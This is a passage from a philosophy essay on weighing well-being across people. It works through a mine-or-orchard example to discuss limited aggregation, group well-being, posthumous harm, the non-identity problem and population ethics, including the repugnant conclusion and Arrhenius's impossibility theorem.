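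A defender can reply that nobody knows what it means for Ana to have twice as much well-being until we choose how to measure it, and that her attitude to risk is a sensible measure. This is a good answer, but it makes the theorem less useful against the priority view, because people who measure well-being differently can accept the same ranking of outcomes and describe it as giving priority to the worse off. Mongin (1994) restated the theorem in a framework like Sen's to make its ethical significance easier to judge, but still considered several questions of interpretation unsettled.

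### Fair chances

The American economist Peter Diamond challenged the second premise in 1967. Suppose Ana and Ben both need a medicine and there is only one dose. Whoever gets it will have a life worth 80, and the other will have one worth 20. Giving the dose to Ana is exactly as good as giving it to Ben. An observer who uses expected utility must say that tossing a coin is no better than handing the dose to Ana, since both possible results of the toss have the same value. But tossing the coin seems fairer, because it gives Ben a chance.

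Broome replies that the results are not really the same. Losing a fair toss differs from never having had a chance, and the difference may be bad for Ben. If being passed over makes him worse off by 1, giving Ana the dose has a value of 99 and the toss a value of 100, so the observer can prefer the toss and still use expected utility. This seems right about Ben, who would have a legitimate complaint. But anyone who can redescribe the results whenever an example looks awkward can make expected utility fit almost any preference. Broome therefore allows a new description only when it identifies a difference that could justify a preference, so the theorem relies on a view about fairness from the start.

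### Whether losses to one person can be made up to another

Rawls thought that utilitarians treat a community as if it were one large person. A woman who has a tooth pulled puts up with pain now to avoid worse pain later, and she is the one who benefits. If the people of the valley open the mine, Ben loses 20 and Ana gains 30, and nothing in Ben's life makes up for his loss. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons.

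Utilitarians can accept that nobody compensates Ben, because they claim only that the outcome is better overall. Someone also loses either way, since Ana doesn't get her 30 without the mine. Rawls's point is better as a reason to doubt that a rule for one life applies to many than as a proof that adding flourishing across people is wrong.

Nozick's utility monster (1974) gets far more well-being from whatever it consumes than other people lose by giving it up, so the sum is greatest when everyone else sacrifices everything to it. Parfit doubted that anyone can imagine such a creature, whose life would have to be millions of times better than ours. The philosopher Nebel pointed out in an online discussion that the example needs assumptions beyond Harsanyi's premises, such as that utility has no upper limit. The priority view handles the monster better. If the monster has a well-being of 10,000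 and would gain 10 by taking 1 from Ben, who has 40, the logarithmic weights make its gain worth about 0.001 and his loss about 0.025.

In 1977 the American philosopher John Taurek asked whom to save when one group is larger than the other. In his example, one man needs all of a drug to survive, and five other people need only a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance of surviving. He argued that nobody suffers five deaths, so the death of five is not a loss five times as great *to* anyone.

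Scanlon's answer begins with a case with one person on each side, where a coin toss seems fair. If a second person joins one side and we still toss the coin, that person's presence has made no difference, as though their life did not matter. *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin 2017) quotes Scanlon's complaint that a principle like Taurek's does not require us to give each person's claim "the same moral force". Taurek could reply that the newcomer does matter, because he too gets an even chance of survival. But that side already had that chance before he joined, and it is hard to believe that saving five people is no better than saving one.

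Yet Scanlon also gave one of the best-known examples against adding up people's gains and losses. Equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has fallen on a man called Jones, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. The staff can free him now only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Otherwise he must wait an hour until the match ends. Scanlon thinks they should free him now, however many people are watching. But suppose the extra pain lowers Jones's wellbeing by 10 units and the interruption lowers each viewer's by a hundred-thousandth of a unit. The viewers' total loss is then greater than Jones's if there are more than a million of them. Giving Jones greater priority raises that threshold, but a large enough audience would still outweigh him.

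People who favour adding usually answer that we impose serious harm for small benefits all the time. City officials let people drive to the cinema knowing that some of them will die on the way. But everyone in the city runs that risk and nearly everyone benefits in return, whereas Jones is already in agony and gets nothing from the match.

### Counting only the claims that are close enough

Many people want to add up benefits to different people in some cases but not in others. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned this into a principle he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. A person's claim to help is stronger the more she would gain from it and the worse off she would be without it. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim against it. Under this principle, we should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, counting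 stronger ones for more. Enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh one death, but no number of mild headaches can.

*Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve 2015) reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and academics. About 64 per cent gave this pair of answers. Another 31 per cent would always prevent the death, and only about 5 per cent thought enough headaches could outweigh the death. Voorhoeve grants that the sample was not representative and that people interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer.

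Voorhoeve also explains which claims are relevant. Suppose a man has a cure that can save either himself from paraplegia or a stranger from death. He may morally keep it, though giving it away would be admirable. He may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache. Voorhoeve proposes that a claim is relevant when we could sympathise with a person who put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. This explains people's judgements rather than only restating them. But it relies on how selfish a person is allowed to be, and one might doubt that a health official with no personal stake should use the same standard.

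The American philosopher Daniel Hausman objected that public health systems spend money on minor ailments, and few people protest. Voorhoeve replies that an untreated cold can turn into a dangerous lung infection, and that people may willingly pay more for a system that also treats small complaints. People do protest when treating minor ailments competes with treating serious ones. In 1990, officials in Oregon ranked capping teeth above treating life-threatening appendicitis because capping teeth was more cost-effective, and the public was outraged.

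The principle has a problem when there are more than two options. Suppose a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, and a billion lost fingers outweigh a thousand cases of paraplegia, but a lost finger is not relevant to a death. If we must choose between helping the thousand and helping the billion, we should save the fingers. If saving one dying person is a third option, the fingers no longer count and we should prevent the paraplegia, so the option of saving that person changes our decision even though we don't take it.

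Voorhoeve thinks ordinary promises work the same way. A man with a spare room may choose to live alone rather than take in an asylum seeker. Then a friend asks to stay, as the man once promised he could. The man may not break his promise just for his own comfort, but he may break it to house the asylum seeker, so his friend's request can lead him to take in the asylum seeker instead of living alone. The comparison shows that such a pattern isn't always irrational. It is less convincing as an account of respect, because the dying person gains nothing from a rule that redirects help from one set of strangers to another.

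Tomlin found a worse problem in groups whose members have different needs. Adding a person in mortal danger can make a group less worth saving. In his examples, ten people facing severe impairment outweigh one facing death, and ten facing mild impairment outweigh one facing severe impairment, but mild impairment is too minor to count against death. A lifeboat is on its way to save a hundred people from mild impairment, which outweighs saving ten others from severe impairment. The crew then learn that someone in the group of a hundred is dying. If we compare every claim with the strongest one in the whole situation, the mild impairments no longer count, the ten outweigh the one dying person, and the crew have to turn round to save the ten.

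We could instead decide whether each claim counts by comparing it only with those on the other side. Suppose we must choose between one dying person and ten people facing severe impairment, whose claims together only just outweigh hers. Then one person facing mild impairment joins her, and a billion others like him join the ten. His claim counts because it competes only with severe impairment, while the billion claims do not count because they compete with a death. His claim could tip the balance, so that we help two people instead of a billion and ten.

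The British philosopher Joe Horton raised a similar problem in 2018. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, describes one half of it as the possibility that the result reverses when two losing groups are combined against the two groups that beat them. Tomlin's figures can illustrate this. In one choice, ten people facing severe impairment only just outweigh someone who is dying. In another, eleven people facing mild impairment outweigh one facing severe impairment. If the two choices are combined and every claim is compared with the death, the claims of the eleven no longer count, and the dying person and the one facing severe impairment together outweigh the ten. Whether the eleven get help could then depend on whether an official considers the two choices together or separately.

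Hart argues that the dilemma is not fatal. Letting a claim's weight shrink gradually as the claims against it grow stronger would also soften the reversals, but the dying person would still make her companions count for less. Most people who accept limited aggregation do so because simple adding seems even worse. Hart notes that simple adding has the same consequences when the small losses are only fleeting itches. I think that is a good reason to keep some limit in cases like Jones's, where one person faces a disaster and everyone else a minor loss, but a poor reason to run a whole health budget by the principle, because hospital patients have needs of every size.

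Limiting aggregation makes little difference in the mine case. Ana stands to lose 30 and Ben 20, which are similar enough that each claim is relevant to the other, so we still have to decide how much extra weight to give Ben for being worse off.

### Whether a community can flourish

All these rules assume that how well a community is doing depends only on how well its members are doing. But people often describe a family or a town itself as thriving, and they appeal to the common good. The common good can mean just the things that benefit everybody, such as clean water and honest courts, and utilitarians can count those benefits person by person. But some goods seem to exist only between people. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued that a shared culture is not a set of separate benefits that each person could have had alone. Even so, it may be valuable only because of what it does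 for the people who share it.

Wiland (2022), in *What Is Group Well-Being?*, sets out four views:

- groups have no well-being, and talk of it is shorthand for talk about their members
- a group's well-being is some mathematical function of its members' well-being
- it depends partly on the members' well-being and partly on other things, such as whether the group achieves its aims
- it does not depend on the members' well-being at all

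He thinks different views may suit different groups. People waiting for a shop to open have no well-being as a group, but a company might do well by its own standards while its staff grow miserable. I wouldn't call the company's success *well-being*, because nobody has a reason to care about a firm's market share for the firm's sake.

Empirical research on teams is hard to interpret for the same reason. The Stockholm School of Economics' *New study* describes a well team as one that is cohesive, has good relationships and can last, and warns that its members may burn out if the team attends only to its own needs. This shows that a team can work well while harming its members, but not that the team's condition is good in itself. In a comment published by McGill University, the Dutch sociologist Ruut Veenhoven treats collective well-being as something that affects people's satisfaction with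 life, not as a separate part of well-being.

Wiland's more interesting suggestion is that a group's well-being may be part of its members' well-being. He imagines Arkansas beating another university in a race where only each team's five fastest runners score. The two sixth runners finish in the same time. The one on the losing team grew up supporting Arkansas and is just as pleased by its victory as the Arkansas runner is. Their feelings, desires and individual achievements match, but Wiland finds it plausible that the Arkansas runner benefits more, because she belongs to the team that did well.

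There is a simpler explanation of the example. On a list of goods that includes achievement, the Arkansas runner is better off in that respect because she helped win a championship and the other runner did not. She did this with other people, but it can count as her achievement without the team itself having any well-being.

Wiland shows that if members and groups do benefit each other, the benefits need not grow without limit. Suppose a scholar's discovery raises her well-being from 50 to 60, which is good for her department, which in turn is good for her, and so on. If a tenth of the department's well-being depends on hers and a tenth of hers depends on the department's, the department rises from 500 to 510, which raises her to about 60.1. The later effects are tiny, so her total never reaches 61.

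Other philosophers value relationships in themselves. Thaddeus Metz, an American philosopher who has long worked in South Africa, developed such an account from Ubuntu, a southern African ethical tradition often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. In 2007 he proposed that an action is right to the extent that it promotes harmony and reduces discord. In his account, harmony means identifying with one another as members of a "we" and caring about one another's good. Metz did not think harmony mattered only because it makes people better off.

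The house where Irena works does not meet both of his conditions. She may well think of herself as one of the household, but her employer shows little concern for her good. The conditions also reduce the worry that harmony is just conformity, since people who silence a dissenter for the sake of unity are not caring about him. However, Metz's principle concerns right action. To make it part of an account of flourishing, one has to add that harmonious relationships are good for the people in them, or that a community can be better without being better for anyone.

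If the mine turned Ana and Ben into enemies, the quarrel would probably make both of them unhappy, and anyone who counts friendship as a good would lower their scores further. The scores of 90 and 40 should already include those losses. Someone who also added a row to the table for the valley's harmony would count them twice, unless she believed the quarrel was bad in some way beyond its effects on Ana, Ben and anyone else.

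## Whether the flourishing of dead people can still change

If the people of the valley open the mine, they will destroy the orchard that Dov planted and wanted them to keep. Dov is dead, so he will never find out. Before we can give him a number in either column, we have to decide whether anything the living do can still make his life better or worse.

Aristotle noticed that after a man has lived happily to old age and died well, his descendants may prosper or come to ruin. It would be odd if the dead man kept changing from happy to wretched along with them, but also odd if their fortunes had no effect on him even for a while. Aristotle calls the view that they have no effect "a very unfriendly doctrine". He concludes that the fortunes of friends seem to affect the dead, but too weakly to make a happy person unhappy. This is a sensible compromise, but it doesn't explain how anything could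 affect the dead.

Most philosophers who discuss the problem assume there is no afterlife, since anyone who still exists after death could suffer harm in the ordinary way. In *David Boonin, Dead Wrong*, Chan (2023) mentions African traditions in which ancestors remain persons as long as the living remember them, so that forgetting them harms them.

### Epicurus's argument

Epicurus, born about forty years after Aristotle, thought that death was nothing to fear. One reason he gave in his *Letter to Menoeceus* was that "all good and evil lie in sensation", and sensation ends with death. He also argued that no one exists at the same time as their own death, because we stop existing when it comes.

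Epicurus was writing about death itself, but his first reason also applies to events after it. If only experiences are good or bad in themselves for a person, anything else can be good or bad for them only by affecting their experience. The mine won't affect Dov's experience, so it can't be bad for him.

The argument about death has a gap, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), because something can be bad for us by preventing good things. Suppose Hilda dies painlessly at 25 and would otherwise have had 25 more good years and then five bad ones. Even a hedonist can say that her death was bad for her, because her life would have contained more pleasure without it. But this reasoning doesn't apply to Dov, because whatever happens to the orchard, his life will contain exactly the pleasure and pain it contained on the day he died. A hedonist can therefore consistently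 regret dying young and not care at all what happens afterwards.

Epicurus's second reason, which seems obvious and doesn't depend on hedonism, is that nothing can be bad for someone at a time when that person doesn't exist. Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, explains that this can't be true of the causes of harm. If a company dumps toxic waste near a house where Jules will be born two years later, it may harm him even though he didn't exist when it dumped the waste. But Jules exists when he falls ill, whereas Dov will not exist when the miners arrive.

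### Harm that nobody feels

In *Death*, Nagel (1970) argued that what we don't know can hurt us. His example was a secret betrayal, which Kagan later developed into the case of the deceived businessman. Nagel thought we are unhappy to discover a betrayal because betrayal is bad for us, and that it would be strange if it were bad only because of that unhappiness.

Nagel also imagined an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the condition of a contented infant. Most people would pity the man, even though he doesn't mind and a baby in the same condition would not be unfortunate. To explain this, we have to compare his condition with the person he was and the person he could have been. Nagel concluded that a misfortune need not occur where and when its victim is, and that breaking a deathbed promise injures the dead man.

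These examples make it hard to believe that all harm is felt, but in both of them the victim is still alive. Nagel suggested that for some purposes we can treat time as another kind of distance. Friends can betray a man a thousand miles away, but that man exists, and a follower of Epicurus will say that this is the difference that matters.

### Harming the person who was alive

In the 1970s the American philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed that the victims of posthumous harm are a person's interests, which can outlast him. He later gave this up because it treated each interest as if it were a little person, and adopted a solution that George Pitcher published in 1984. As Hauskeller (2017) summarises it, an event harms someone when it goes against one of his more important desires or interests. People have such desires about what will happen after they die, and later events can defeat those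 desires. On Pitcher's view, the victim is the living person who had the desire, so opening the mine would harm Dov as he was at fifty, pruning his trees.

An obvious objection is that this requires the mine to change the past. In Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead*, the philosopher Walter Ott compares it to reaching back decades to punch one's great-grandfather on the nose. But later events often settle what is true of earlier ones without causing anything to happen in the past. In one of Heathwood's examples, Mia puts out a cigarette and says it is the last she will ever smoke. If she smokes another in five years, that makes her claim false without changing anything about today's cigarette. Boonin's *Dead Wrong* (2019) similarly describes a baseball fan who in January wanted something to be true that turned out to be false because of the World Series in October.

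According to Pitcher, a posthumous event harms a person at all the times when he had the desire it defeats, and only then. If Dov wanted the valley to keep its orchard from when he was thirty until he died at eighty, and a mine destroyed the orchard after his death, then he was worse off for those fifty years, even though nobody had yet proposed the mine. This is strange, because he was healthy and contented in those years. David Velleman thinks later events can change the value of a whole life, but he rejects Pitcher's account for this reason. He thinks how well someone is doing now is a fact about the present, not about his relation to the future.

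Other philosophers place the harm after death, when the event happens, and accept that someone can be harmed at a time when they don't exist. This view relies on the principle that a harm occurs at the time of the event the person wanted. Heathwood points out a further problem with this principle, which is that it implies that a woman who recently became a Dodgers fan, and wishes they had won in 2018, was worse off in 2018, before she cared about the team.

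A third possibility is that the harm has no date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how this could work for death. When we say that a man's death was bad for him, we compare his actual life with the longer one he would have had, and the result is true at all times if it is true at all. The same could be said about Dov's life with and without the orchard. Heathwood objects that ridicule seems to harm a living person when it happens, so it looks arbitrary to say that only posthumous ridicule harms someone at no time. That is a fair objection to a general theory of harm, but the people of the valley can compare lifetime scores without knowing in which years Dov was worse off.

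### Partridge, Taylor and Boonin

The American philosopher Ernest Partridge argued in 1981 that nothing that happens after a person's death can change any moment of that person's life. He also argued that thwarting a desire harms people only if they still have it, and that the dead no longer desire anything.

This second argument is harder to answer than the one about causation. The philosopher Richard Brandt gave the example of his six-year-old son, who wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. If he no longer wants to when the day comes, nobody thinks staying at home is bad for him. Derek Parfit answered that some desires are conditional on their own persistence, meaning that we want them fulfilled only if we still have them when the time comes. The boy's desire was probably like this, but Dov wanted the valley to keep the orchard whether or not he went on wanting it.

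But suppose the boy had insisted that he wanted the ride even if he later changed his mind. He still seems to lose nothing by staying at home. A defender of posthumous harm might say that a desire stops counting when someone changes his mind, which Dov never did. Heathwood replies that we could also ignore the boy's wish if he had lost it through a blow to the head. Perhaps we can ignore it because the man of fifty has new wishes to replace it, while Dov has none. That would explain both cases, though it seems odd that a wish should matter more because its owner is no longer alive to have others.

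James Stacey Taylor, who calls his own position "full-blooded Epicureanism", accepts that later events can make earlier statements true or false, but asks why we should think they can make earlier harms occur in the same way. Heathwood answers that if having a frustrated desire is bad for a person, and burying a man makes it true that his desire for cremation was frustrated, no further step is needed. This seems right, but only for someone who already thinks that frustrated desires are bad for people who never learn of them, which Taylor, a hedonist, does not.

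Boonin therefore begins with living people. His main example, as described in Timmerman's (2022) review of the book, is Carol, who secretly cheats on Bob without ever affecting his experience. Boonin expects most readers to agree that she harms Bob. He argues that the best explanation is that she frustrates Bob's desire that she be faithful, and adds that people also have desires about what happens after they die. The American painter Clyfford Still wanted his work either kept together in one museum or locked away. About thirty years after his death, roughly 2,400 pieces went to such a museum. On Boonin's view, this was good for Still, and splitting up the collection would have harmed him.

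Timmerman admires the argument but thinks it will mainly persuade people who already find desire theories plausible. Chan thinks it can persuade others too, because someone who considers honest relationships good in themselves can also say that Carol harms Bob, and can then accept posthumous harm without a desire theory. That doesn't quite follow, because Bob's relationship is dishonest while he is alive, and someone who thinks this is bad for him can still deny that anything on her list of goods changes after death.

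### Theories of well-being and the orchard

The answer for Dov depends mostly on which theory of well-being is true.

| What makes a life go well | Would the mine make Dov's life worse? |
|---|---|
| Pleasure and the absence of pain | No |
| Satisfaction, by the person's own rating | No, because he can't change his rating |
| Believing that one is getting what one wants | No, if he died believing that the orchard would stay |
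| Fulfilment of all desires | Yes |
| Fulfilment of desires about one's own life | Yes, if the orchard's future is part of his life |
| Fulfilment of desires that only events in one's lifetime can fulfil | No |
| A list of goods that includes achievement | Perhaps |

The American philosopher Mark Overvold proposed a restriction like the one in the next-to-last row because he could not see how events after someone's death could serve that person's interests. It is difficult to settle the matter by first finding the right theory of well-being, because people, like Overvold, choose between versions of the theory partly by what they already think about the dead. Hedonism also has an impure version, on which a pleasure is worth more if what the person is pleased about is true. The mine would then reduce the value of the pleasure Dov took in thinking that the orchard would outlast him.

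People who count achievement as part of flourishing disagree about when an achievement is complete. If Dov's achievement was to turn bare ground into a working orchard, he completed it before he died and nothing later can undo it. But if it was to give the valley something lasting, the mine undoes it. The philosopher Dorothy Grover has suggested that later events can change the value of what a person accomplished. This is plausible when they reveal a fault in the work. A bridge that collapses a week after its builder's death was probably never much of an achievement. But if an enemy bombs a sound bridge a century later, the builder seems to have achieved just as much as before. The mine is more like the bomb, so people who value achievement have only a weak reason to conclude that Dov flourished less.

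Desire theorists have a stronger reason, and it could change the decision. If only Ana and Ben count, the mine leads by 130 to 120. If fulfilling Dov's wish adds more than 10 to his lifetime well-being, the orchard has the larger total. Someone who agrees with Aristotle that the effects on the dead are very weak would still choose the mine.

### When the dead outnumber the living

Suppose 600 earlier residents of the valley, all now dead, shared Dov's wish for it to stay as it was, and that fulfilling this wish adds just 0.02 to the lifetime well-being of each. Together they add 12 points to the orchard's total, enough to put it ahead of the mine even without Dov. Each further generation with the same wish would make it harder for the living to change anything. Far more people have died than are alive now, and most people who ever lived in a country may well have wanted it to keep one religion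 or forbid divorce. Chan notes that concern for dead and future people could guide our actions more than concern for the living does, because there are so many of them.

However many dead people there are, only their wishes that bear on the decision count, and these can conflict. Some of the valley's dead may have wanted a mine that would give their grandchildren work. But the outcome then depends on what past people happened to want, and many would say that the living should be free to decide about divorce whatever the dead wanted.

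Pitcher's account gives no reason for wishes to lose weight as the centuries pass, because it places the harm in the person's lifetime. A woman who died in 1726 had her wish while she was alive, just as Dov did. Aristotle, however, thought it would be odd if descendants' fortunes had no effect "for some time", which perhaps suggests that the effect fades.

Boonin offers two better restrictions. Timmerman reports that Boonin counts a desire only if what the person wants is relevant to her own life. This would exclude the desires of most of the 600 residents, who had only a general preference about the valley's future, but probably not those of Dov, who spent decades on the orchard. It would also exclude most people's wishes about other people's divorces. It would not exclude the wish of a missionary who devoted his life to keeping a country in one faith. Deciding which desires are about a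 person's own life is also no easier once the person has died.

Boonin also suggests weighing desires by their strength. Chan finds this too hasty for hard cases such as the cemeteries of Paris, which were overflowing in the late eighteenth century. The city moved the bones to an ossuary, where tourists now look at them. Many of the dead would probably have hated this, but the living needed the land. Weighing desires by strength also leaves the problem of numbers, because enough weak desires can still outweigh a strong one.

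Limiting aggregation, as Voorhoeve does for competing claims, deals with this more directly. Ana would lose 30 without the mine, and a loss of 0.02 to each dead person is too small to compete with that, whether there are 600 of them or many more. Dov's loss might be large enough to count. Limited aggregation still has its problems, but it gives a reasonable result here. Counting only desires that people still have would avoid the numbers altogether, but it would also mean ignoring Dov and Still.

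A desire theorist who counts only informed desires can also question whether the 600 really wanted what they seemed to want. Someone who died three hundred years ago knew nothing of modern medicine or of what the income from a mine could buy. Her wish may have depended on believing that life in the valley would never change. This is a good reason not to take old wishes at face value, but the living must then decide what the dead would have wanted, and they may conclude that the dead would have agreed with them because it suits them to think so.

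### Promises and redress

Even if nothing can harm the dead, the living may still have duties to them. Suppose Ana promised Dov on his deathbed that she would keep the orchard. She has a reason to keep her word whether or not breaking it would lower his lifetime well-being. Partridge held that we can wrong the dead without harming them. Heathwood lists several ways that burying a man who wanted cremation might wrong him without harming him, such as by breaking a promise, violating his rights or using his property without his consent.

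Some philosophers start from the claim that slandering the dead obviously wrongs them, and argue that the best explanation is that it harms them. This argument is weaker if rights or promises explain the wrong equally well. Someone who is sure that the dead cannot be harmed may also reason in reverse and conclude that they cannot be wronged. Ott takes this view in Philosophy Now, holding that people have duties only to those they can harm or benefit. In his example, Jimmy sells the late Mrs White's laundromat and squanders the money, and Ott can find nobody whom Jimmy has harmed.

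Jimmy may still have wronged living people. Anyone who makes a will relies on others to respect it, and people who see wills ignored will worry about their own. A hedonist can support honoring wills and deathbed promises for that reason. But this gives Ana no reason to keep a promise that only she and Dov knew about, and most people would think she has a reason to keep it.

A duty based on a promise is also less likely to let the interests of the dead outweigh those of the living, because Ana made a promise to Dov, but nobody promised anything to the 600 earlier residents. Her promise belongs outside the sum of well-being, as a limit on what she may do or a reason to weigh against that sum. Including it in Dov's score would treat breaking it as a harm to him, but her duty to keep it may not depend on harm. She might still be right to break it if Ben's life depended on the mine.

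Redress for past wrongs raises the same issue on a larger scale. Debates about reparations for slavery in the United States usually concern living descendants and the institutions that supported slavery. Chan suggests that if the dead can benefit, reparations might also benefit the enslaved people themselves. On a desire theory, this is plausible for those who wanted justice for themselves or a better life for their children, as many surely did. It is impossible on a hedonist theory, because nothing can now reduce what they suffered. A hedonist can still support reparations, either because they would help living people or because a debt for stolen labour, like other debts, passes to the heirs of those who were owed it.

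## Future people: who they will be and how many

The mine leads by 10 points if we leave out Cleo, who will be born in fifty years. If we count her well-being without discounting it for the delay, the orchard leads, with 60 + 60 + 60 = 180 points to the mine's 90 + 40 + 30 = 160.

This assumes that the same girl will be born whatever the valley decides, which is almost certainly false.

### A different child

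A mine would bring in workers and change when people are at home, so some couples would meet who otherwise wouldn't, and others would conceive at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that even a split second's delay in conception would probably mean a different sperm cell and therefore a different person. Parfit asked how many of us could honestly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

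Suppose that Cleo will be born only if there is a mine, and Nils only if there is an orchard. Her life would be worth 30 and his 60. The mine isn't worse for Cleo, because her life is good and she would not exist without the mine. It isn't worse for Nils either, because he will never exist if there is a mine. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. The mine is still worse for Ben, but the drop from 60 to 30 fifty years from now no longer counts against it. If we consider only Ana and Ben, who will exist either way, the mine is better.

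The non-identity problem arises when a decision affects which people will exist. In Parfit's best-known example, a community can use up its natural resources or conserve them. Using them up makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. But everyone alive by then owes their existence to the decision, so it has not made any of them worse off, as long as their lives are worth living. Parfit thought that such a great fall in the quality of life must still give the community some reason to conserve.

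Some philosophers accept that such choices aren't wrong. This is much easier to believe about private life than about a community that ruins its land. Your father was not necessarily wrong to have you, even if he could have had a healthier and happier child with another woman. Others argue that the mine can harm Cleo without making her worse off than she would have been, because it causes her to suffer. But if she is glad to be alive and could not have lived without that suffering, it is hard to say what she has to complain about. A third reply is that the attitudes of the people who decide are what make the choice wrong. That would explain why it is wrong to open a mine out of greed, but not why it is wrong to open one after careful thought about future generations.

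The simplest solution is to give up the person-affecting view and compare lives without asking whose they are. Nils's 60 is then better than Cleo's 30, just as 60 was better than 30 when both figures were Cleo's.

### Happy lives and miserable ones

Giving up the person-affecting view means rejecting something many people believe. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people". A couple who decide against having a child have not deprived anyone of a good life.

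Broome showed that this neutrality can't mean that adding a happy person leaves the world exactly as good as before. If adding Cleo and adding Nils each did that, the world with Cleo would be exactly as good as the world with Nils, even though Nils's life is better. A defender could reply that after adding either child, the world is neither better nor worse than before, nor exactly as good. The world with Nils can then still be better than the world with Cleo, because his life is better.

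Hardly anyone is neutral about creating a life of unrelieved agony. Philosophers use the term "the asymmetry" for the view that it is bad to create a miserable person but not good to create a happy one. This view is attractive but hard to justify. If a happy life can't benefit someone because she would otherwise never have existed, the same reasoning seems to show that a miserable life can't harm her. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues 2022) describes one solution, defended by Nebel, in which a bad life can be worse for a person than never existing but a good life can't be better. This raises the question of why existence should be comparable with non-existence only when the life is bad.

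The asymmetry also seems to favour human extinction. Some future people will certainly have miserable lives, and if the happy lives of others count for nothing, they cannot offset that misery. Some defenders of the asymmetry dispute this argument.

### Four more lives

The mine would also cause four more people to exist, each with a life worth 10. In *Future generations*, Parfit (1982) distinguished choices that affect who will exist from choices that affect how many people will exist. Even philosophers who agree about Cleo and Nils disagree about the second kind of choice.

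On the total view, the best population has the largest sum of well-being, and on the average view, it has the highest average. On a critical-level view, adding a person makes an outcome better only if that person's well-being is above some positive level k, so a life with well-being w contributes w − k. The table uses k = 15.

| View | Mine | Orchard | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 90 + 40 + 30 + (4 × 10) = 200 | 60 + 60 + 60 = 180 | Mine |
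| Average | 200 ÷ 7 ≈ 28.6 | 180 ÷ 3 = 60 | Orchard |
| Critical level of 15 | 75 + 25 + 15 − (4 × 5) = 95 | 45 + 45 + 45 = 135 | Orchard |
| Only people who exist either way | 90 + 40 = 130 | 60 + 60 = 120 | Mine |

The mine is better on the total view (first row) because the four extra lives count. It is also better on the person-affecting view (last row), because neither those lives nor the difference between Cleo and Nils counts. The result in the third row depends on the critical level. At 5 the two plans tie at 165, and below 5 the mine is better.

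The best-known objection to the total view is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with lives worth 90 have a total of 900 billion. A little over nine trillion people with lives worth 0.1 have a larger total, so on the total view their existence would be better. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius 2000) suggests that such lives might contain ecstasies that only just outweigh their agonies, or might consist of assembly-line work, potatoes and piped music. The reasoning is the same as in McTaggart's case of the long-lived oyster, except that the small amounts of good belong to different people.

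The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion but has worse problems. If ten people are in agony at −100, adding an eleventh at −90 raises the average, so on this view it is an improvement. The average view can also favour creating misery over creating happiness, which Arrhenius calls the sadistic conclusion. Suppose the orchard has three people at 60, and we could add either one person at −10 or ten people at 30. The miserable person lowers the average to 42.5 and the ten happy people lower it to about 36.9, so on the average view it is better to add the miserable person.

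Critical-level views, which the economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson developed, lead to the same conclusion. With a critical level of 15, one person at −10 contributes −25 and six people at 10 contribute −30. In fact, any population in hell is better than some sufficiently large population in which every life is worth living. An outcome can also be worse on these views even though it has more people and all of them are better off. If a childless couple have lives worth 5 each, they contribute −20. If they had three children and all five people had lives worth 10, the family would contribute −25.

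Several philosophers have looked for a compromise between total and average well-being. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng multiplied average well-being by a number that rises with population size, but more and more slowly. His formula works like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones. But Arrhenius shows that under one version of it, if one person has a life worth 100, adding someone at −1 is better than adding two people at +1. Theodore Sider instead gave less weight to each successive happy person, counting the happiest first. This avoids the repugnant conclusion, but Sider rejected his own formula because it gives the most weight to the people who are best off.

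### Why no formula has worked

Ng also proved that compromises like these have to fail somewhere. Suppose a population has ten people with welfare of 100, and 10,000 people with welfare of 1 are added without affecting the first ten. This doesn't seem to make things worse, since the added lives are worth living. The total is now 11,000. A population of 10,010 people who all have welfare of 1.1 seems better than this one, because its total is 11,011 and everyone is equally well off. But then it is also better than the original ten people, and with larger numbers the same steps lead to the repugnant conclusion. As Spears and Budolfson recount in *Repugnant conclusions*, any plausible ranking must either imply that conclusion or reject one of these two steps.

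Many philosophers are willing to reject the first step and say that adding people with very poor lives can make things worse. Arrhenius therefore proved a theorem that does without it. He showed that no ranking of all possible populations by well-being alone can meet all of these conditions:

- If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
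- If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still.
- Enough excellent lives can make up for one slightly miserable life, so that adding them all is at least as good as adding equally many people whose lives are barely worth living.
- The repugnant conclusion is false.
- The sadistic conclusion is false.
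- A perfectly equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with a lower total.

The five populations below show how the conditions conflict. The figures assume that ten excellent lives are enough for the third condition, and that ten people at 100 are at least as good as any number of people at 4 or less. If more than ten were needed, the other figures would have to be larger too.

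| | People | Why it is at least as good as the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,020 at 2 | It is equal and has a larger total |
| 2 | 20 at 100 and 2,000 at 1 | Adding 2,000 good lives can't be worse than adding one miserable life |
| 3 | 20 at 100 and 1 at −1 | Ten of the excellent lives make up for the slightly miserable one |
| 4 | 10 at 100 and 11 at 4 | Explained below |
| 5 | 10 at 100 and 2,010 at 3 | |

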